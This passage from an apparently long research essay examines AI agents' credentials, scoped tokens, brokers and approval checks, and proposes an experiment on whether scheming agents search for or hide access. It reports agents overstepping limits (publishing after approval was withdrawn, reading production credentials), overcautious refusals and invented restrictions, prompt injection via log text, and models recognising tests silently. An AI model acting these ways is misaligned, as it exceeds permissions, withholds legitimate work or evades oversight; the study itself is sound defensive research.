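Lim and Neo's method reduces the problem. A judge model compared their continued sessions with other real sessions and picked the continued ones as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions 43% of the time, and scenarios that a model invented from scratch 29% of the time. In 900 runs across all their scenarios, no agent stated that it was in a test, and only five seemed unsure. But some agents may have noticed without mentioning it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to a passage that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

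### An experiment that separates access from belief

A cleaner test would give every agent the same task and vary what the agent can reach independently of what it can read about its access. Ambient authority makes this possible, because a machine can have a cloud role that no file mentions.

Suppose researchers build a sealed copy of the invented shop, where the agent has to correct a sales report. It can do so without any special access. It also has a long-term goal that conflicts with the shop's plans, so it has a reason to scheme. In half of the runs, the machine has a role that can change the shop's simulated live software. In half of each group, a settings file that the agent must read for its task includes a line describing that role. This gives four groups:

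| | The file describes the role | The file doesn't mention the role |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has the role | The agent has access and can know it | The agent has access but would have to discover it |
| The machine doesn't have the role | The agent would probably believe, wrongly, that it has access | The agent has no access and no reason to think otherwise |

The description would be one ordinary line among many in a file the agent has a good reason to open. This avoids the suspicious timing of a key that appears just after a refusal.

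The researchers would record whether the agent tried to use the role, whether it searched for access that its task didn't require, and whether it hid either in its final report. To measure what the agent believed, they could pause each run after it had read the file, make a copy, and ask the copy what it could reach and whether it thought it was in a test. The original run would continue without the question and so couldn't be influenced by it. A scheming model might lie in its answers, so the researchers would also want to compare them with its written reasoning and, if they could, with the output of a probe.

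Until an agent tests its access, the real permissions can't affect its behaviour. Agents that read the same file should therefore behave alike up to that point, whether or not the role exists. If they don't, something else in the environment is revealing the difference. Among these agents, those that believe they have access should try to use it more often. If stated belief makes no difference, either the agents aren't acting on what they believe or their statements are a poor measure of it.

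Adding two kinds of runs would help distinguish the three views. Some runs would be much longer, giving agents time to search. In others, the agent would learn that it would receive wider access later, and the run would continue until that access arrived.

| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Covert planning and attempts occur almost only when the file describes the role, even in long runs | Planning |
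| Agents that aren't told about the role look for access, and in long runs those that have the role use it about as often as agents that were told | Search |
| Agents that expect wider access make fewer attempts beforehand than agents that don't, then act when it arrives | Patience |

More than one view could be right. Agents might search for this information when a goal is urgent but otherwise wait, and a weak model might fail to plan where a stronger one would find what it needed.

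If no agent misbehaved in any group, the result would be hard to interpret, because the agents might be honest, might have recognised the test, or might be waiting for something better than the promised access. Researchers could narrow this down by including a model they had trained to have a hidden goal. If that model didn't misbehave either, the experiment would probably be too short or too easy to recognise as a test.

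The experiment would also need many runs. If agents attempted misuse in 3% of runs in one group and 6% in another, the researchers would need about 750 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is 3,000 runs per model, not counting the longer runs, compared with 100 per model in Lim and Neo's credential test.

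## What changes when credentials are hidden, narrowed or made short-lived?

An experiment can vary an agent's access separately from its knowledge of that access, but a company usually changes both when it decides how to supply credentials. The company can hide a secret behind a service that makes calls for the agent, narrow what the credential permits, or make it expire sooner. These measures have different effects, and companies often combine them.

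### Posting one code change

Suppose an agent at the invented online shop has fixed a bug and needs to post the change to the company's code host, where a developer will review it. The shop has 40 repositories, and the fix belongs in one of them. The shop could supply the access in any of these ways:

- The agent reads a permanent token from an environment file. The token can read and change code in all 40 repositories.
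- The agent calls a tool named `post_change`. A separate service, or broker, adds the same permanent token to the request and forwards it to the code host.
- The agent receives a token that can only propose changes to the one repository and expires after 15 minutes.

| | Permanent token in a file | Brokered call | Narrow 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Change code in any repository, and copy the token | Make any request the broker will forward, but not copy the token | Propose changes to one repository, and copy the token |
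| What it can infer | The issuer and type of token, but not its full scope | That the shop has connected its code host, plus anything the tool's description mentions | The issuer, and the exact scope and expiry if the token is readable |
| Sound estimate of its leverage | Write access to 40 repositories with no end date, for the agent and anyone who gets a copy | Everything the broker's rules allow, for as long as the agent can call it | Proposals to one repository for 15 minutes, plus anything a proposal sets off automatically |

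With the broker, the agent can't save the token for later sessions, print it in a log or send it to a stranger. But if the broker forwards every request, the agent can still change all 40 repositories during its run. It may not know this, since the tool's description mentions only posting changes. The broker could therefore lower the agent's estimate of what it can do much more than it lowers the agent's actual access. An assessor should read the broker's rules instead of relying on what the agent can see.

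An agent with the narrow token can do far less than the brokered agent, though it may have more information about its access. In the five-part calculation of success, narrowing the token reduces the scope term to zero for any act outside the one repository, and expiry reduces the validity term to zero after 15 minutes. Hiding the token changes neither term for requests the broker will forward.

If an agent can request a new token whenever the old one expires, its access lasts as long as its run, and the time limit only restricts the use of stolen copies. Expiry also doesn't undo a harmful change the agent made while the token was valid. If a proposal from the agent starts a pipeline with wider permissions, an estimate of what the agent can reach has to include what the pipeline can do.

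The PocketOS token was like the permanent token in the file. A broker that forwarded every request would have let the deletion through. A token limited to web domains would have stopped it, but Railway didn't offer one.

Some designs both hide credentials and narrow access. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system in which a proxy beside each agent holds the keys and limits how often the agent can make calls, which addresses it can reach and how much it can send. Someone who took over the agent could still do whatever the proxy allows. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose giving the agent a permission that covers a specific type of action and can't be passed on. They present a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

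*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) tried to measure the effect of narrowing credentials by simulating 2,000 cases in which an attacker takes over a sub-agent, in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When all agents shared one broad token, the sub-agent could take any of these actions. With a token limited to its own sub-task, it could take 1.5 on average. This result largely follows from the set-up, because the researchers defined the narrow tokens to fit the sub-tasks. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The simulation does illustrate that when a company adds systems, the reach of a broad token grows but that of a narrow one doesn't.

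A token limited to its user's permissions can still be too broad for the task. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, gives the example of a scientist who belongs to two projects and asks an agent to find out why a job failed in one of them. If hostile text in a log leads the agent to read the other project's data, the computer allows it because the scientist has permission to open those files. To prevent this, the scientist's computing centre would have to limit the agent to the project it is working on.

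### A test of a credential vault

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a commercial broker called Corvic Security Vault. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the product, and they ran the tests in their own account.

The vault stores each credential in a "connector" together with the address of the service it belongs to. Code that an agent runs can access only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to the service's address, the vault adds the credential without exposing it to the code.

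On September 27, 2026, the researchers ran two experiments, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service. They wrote down the secure outcome for each of 16 checks before running them. The code searched for credentials in environment variables, common file locations and the cloud provider's internal service for issuing them. It also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and to services unrelated to the connector.

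All 16 checks had the secure outcome. GitHub accepted a request as authenticated, although the code that sent it contained no token. None of the 20 environment variables held a recognisable secret, and the three websites received no credentials. OpenAI's service, which was unrelated to either connector, replied that the request lacked authentication.

The FRED connector kept its key secret but didn't work. The vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, so FRED rejected the request. The researchers counted this separately, as a functional failure. It shows that storing credentials in one place doesn't ensure they are configured correctly.

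These are reasonable checks of whether the vault hides a credential, but they are few and the vendor chose them. They also used fixed code, so they provide no evidence about what an agent would do with the access. Kenney and colleagues write that the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection test on agents that use the vault.

They also rated eight threats out of 25, before and after adding the vault. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but that for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are opinions, not measurements, though the second rating is more credible because it doesn't help sell the product. It is also consistent with the code-posting example, where the broker's token is as broad as the one in the file.

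### CredLeakBench and the cost of caution

An agent that holds secrets itself has to decide where to send them. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models do this when some requests are phishing, in which a fake message or page tries to collect login details. The agents worked in a sealed simulation with fictional services and accounts. The researchers counted a leak only if an agent actually submitted account information to an unauthorised destination.

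In the "directed" setting, the user gave the agent a web address and asked it to log in. In the "autonomous" setting, the user asked it to sort an inbox and never mentioned logging in. Half of the cases in each setting were phishing and half were legitimate. The researchers counted a legitimate case as a false refusal if the agent submitted no form, whether or not it said it was refusing.

| Model | Leaks, directed | False refusals, directed | Leaks, autonomous | False refusals, autonomous |
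|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The seventh model, the small and old Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked most often in the directed setting, at 76.7%.

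Every model leaked less in the autonomous setting but also left much more legitimate work undone. Some of this caution may be reasonable. A person who asks an assistant to sort an inbox may not want it to log in to a bank, even if the bank's message is genuine.

A third setting, "recovery", tested whether an agent could reject a fake link and finish a real task through the service's true address. Success rates ranged from 0% for Opus 4.8 to 27.7% for GPT-5-mini. Opus 4.8 never leaked anything in this setting and usually flagged the message instead of acting on it, which would protect the user's account but leave the task undone.

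In the directed setting, five of the seven models leaked less and refused less when the researchers gave them the official addresses and told them to compare before logging in. GPT-5-mini's leaks fell from 71.9% to 22.4% and its false refusals from 25.0% to 1.6%. The agents still tended to check only the site's name. Across the directed setting, Opus 4.8 submitted information in 90.6% of the cases where the name was right but the connection was unencrypted.

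The benchmark's "vault policy" is only an instruction to release information at official addresses. In the autonomous setting, it cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's leaks from 16.7% to 6.2% but raised its false refusals from 31.2% to 87.5%. Ahmed and colleagues did not test a real broker. A broker that ties each password to an address, as Corvic's vault does, should not send it to a site with a misspelled name, even if the site fools the agent. It wouldn't protect identity numbers or other personal details that the agent has to type into forms itself.

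### Checking authorization when the action takes effect

A narrow, short-lived token can remain valid after the people in charge change their minds. Suppose a release manager approves deploying a new version of the shop's software. The agent reads the approval and starts preparing the deployment. Three minutes later the manager withdraws the approval, but the agent doesn't check again. Its token has 12 minutes left, and the software and its destination haven't changed, so a service that checks only those things installs the new version.

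Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a remedy for this kind of case. The service that makes the change has to confirm, in the same indivisible operation as the change itself, that a current approval covers exactly this action. If it checked earlier, the manager could withdraw the approval before the change was made.

This is harder when one system stores approvals and another makes the changes. The approval system can then issue a permit that works once, for one exact action, and soon expires. The permit reintroduces a small gap, because it can still work until it expires, even if the approval has been withdrawn.

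Known faults in agent products suggest that the problem is real. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security notices about approvals in three products. In five, the approval remained in force after a relevant change. For example, a user approved running a script, and the program ran it after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the program did something other than what the user had approved.

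He also had agents fix bugs in real software and publish the results, but withdrew the approval to publish after the agents had read it. With agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a service that didn't check the approval published all 12 unapproved changes. A service that checked it published none of those, but did publish all 12 changes that were still approved. Two weaker models rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

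The checking service blocks unapproved changes by design, so how the agents handled the refusal is more informative. In 11 of 12 cases, they followed their instructions and published to a staging area for which they had separate approval. Santos-Grueiro's program for the check added less than a millisecond on average to operations of about 50 milliseconds. But the check can't help if the manager approves something harmful, or if the agent can make the change through a service that doesn't check.

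### What narrow access costs

Someone has to work out what each task requires. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, then comparing the number of tools each model called with the minimum the request needed. A request to check a balance, for instance, needs one call, but an agent might also look up recent transactions. Without restrictions, the models called on average between 1.18 and 2.39 times the minimum number of tools.

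When the prompt listed exactly the tools that the request needed, this fell to 0.96 times, and the agents still called 95% of the tools they needed. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion. The benefit therefore depends on an exact list, which the researchers note is rarely available in practice. Such a list is even harder to write for exploratory work, since a programmer looking for the cause of a bug doesn't know in advance which files matter.

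*AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system for agents that lets users choose between security and convenience. A user can write the permissions by hand and have the agent ask when it needs more, or let a language model write them and keep widening them until the agent's request succeeds. The paper presents the manual method as safest, because hostile text could manipulate a model that writes permissions. But an employee who has to answer dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

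Short-lived credentials can also interrupt legitimate work. If the shop's tests take 20 minutes, a 15-minute token issued at the start will expire before the agent can post its change. In one of Santos-Grueiro's stress tests, 16 operations ran at once on a desktop computer. Almost none finished when permits lasted a tenth of a second, but about 99% did when permits lasted one second. The shop could mostly avoid this problem by issuing the token when the agent is ready to post.

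### What tool descriptions still reveal

Hiding a token doesn't hide the system it gives access to, because the tool descriptions are still in the agent's context. An agent that sees 40 tools has a rough idea of which systems the company uses. The scaffold could list only the tools a task needs, which would also reduce unnecessary tool use. In *OverAct*, excess calls rose as the researchers increased the number of available tools from 4 to 24, then levelled off.

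A shorter list of tools is a safeguard only if the company also removes access to the tools it leaves out. If the broker still accepts requests for tools that it no longer describes, an agent could discover them during a run. The company also has to describe the tools the agent needs, because an agent can't use a tool it doesn't know about.

### Whether to tell an agent its limits

An agent that doesn't know what it is allowed to do can find out by trying, and some of its attempts may succeed. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can widen its access step by step while pursuing the user's goal, with no attacker involved, because the extra access looks useful. This risk is a reason to tell the agent its limits at the start.

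In the most direct test, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks that offered opportunities to overstep. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of the company's production credentials. Each task had two versions of the prompt, identical except that one stated what the user had consented to. Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs with the statement and in 17.1% of the matching runs without it. Removing the statement also raised the rate for every other model in the comparison, by at least 11.9 percentage points.

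Qu and colleagues see this as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent that reads its limits no longer has to work them out, but companies state limits for that reason. The researchers counted reading sensitive files as well as changing or deleting things, so the result covers some of the searching people worry about. However, an unusually explicit statement of consent might make an agent suspect a test.

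Without a stated scope, rates also depended on whether the scaffold, the software around the model, paused for permission. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5% across the benchmark, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products.

Limits seem to work better when they are specific. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studied the notes that agents write for whoever continues their work. When the prompt said only "Some actions need approval", the notes sometimes contained restrictions that nobody had set. A sentence specifying where approval applied reduced the share of notes with such restrictions from 5.0% to 1.8%, and from 1.8% to 0.3% in a second set of tasks. The agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often. Tone may matter less, since agents in *ScopeBench* (2026) broke their limits about as often with a casual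 message as with a formal document.

Agents also need to be told when their authorization changes. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, each model did 36 runs, and during each run someone withdrew an approval or changed a condition it depended on. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authorization in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a timely notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Sonnet 5.5 in none. Letting agents look up the current status was less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always checked and completed the task without authorization in two runs, but Sonnet 5.5 checked in only 12 runs and went ahead without authorization in 22.

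*KAIJU* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' actions, recommends generic error messages because detailed refusals can show a model where the limits are. *AC4A* instead favors telling a refused agent what was refused, so that it can ask for permission or do something else. A company can largely address both concerns by stating what the agent may do without listing everything it may not. "You may propose changes to this repository" sets a clear limit and reveals nothing about the other 39, while a list of forbidden systems would tell the agent that they exist.

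These experiments support telling agents their limits to reduce overreach, but none of them gave an agent a hidden goal. A scheming agent might use a stated limit to learn what people expect of it. Even agents without a long-term plan can disregard limits they understand, as most of OpenAI's agents did when they recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope. Stating a limit lowers the chance that an agent tries something unauthorised, but whether the attempt works still depends on what its credentials or the broker allow.
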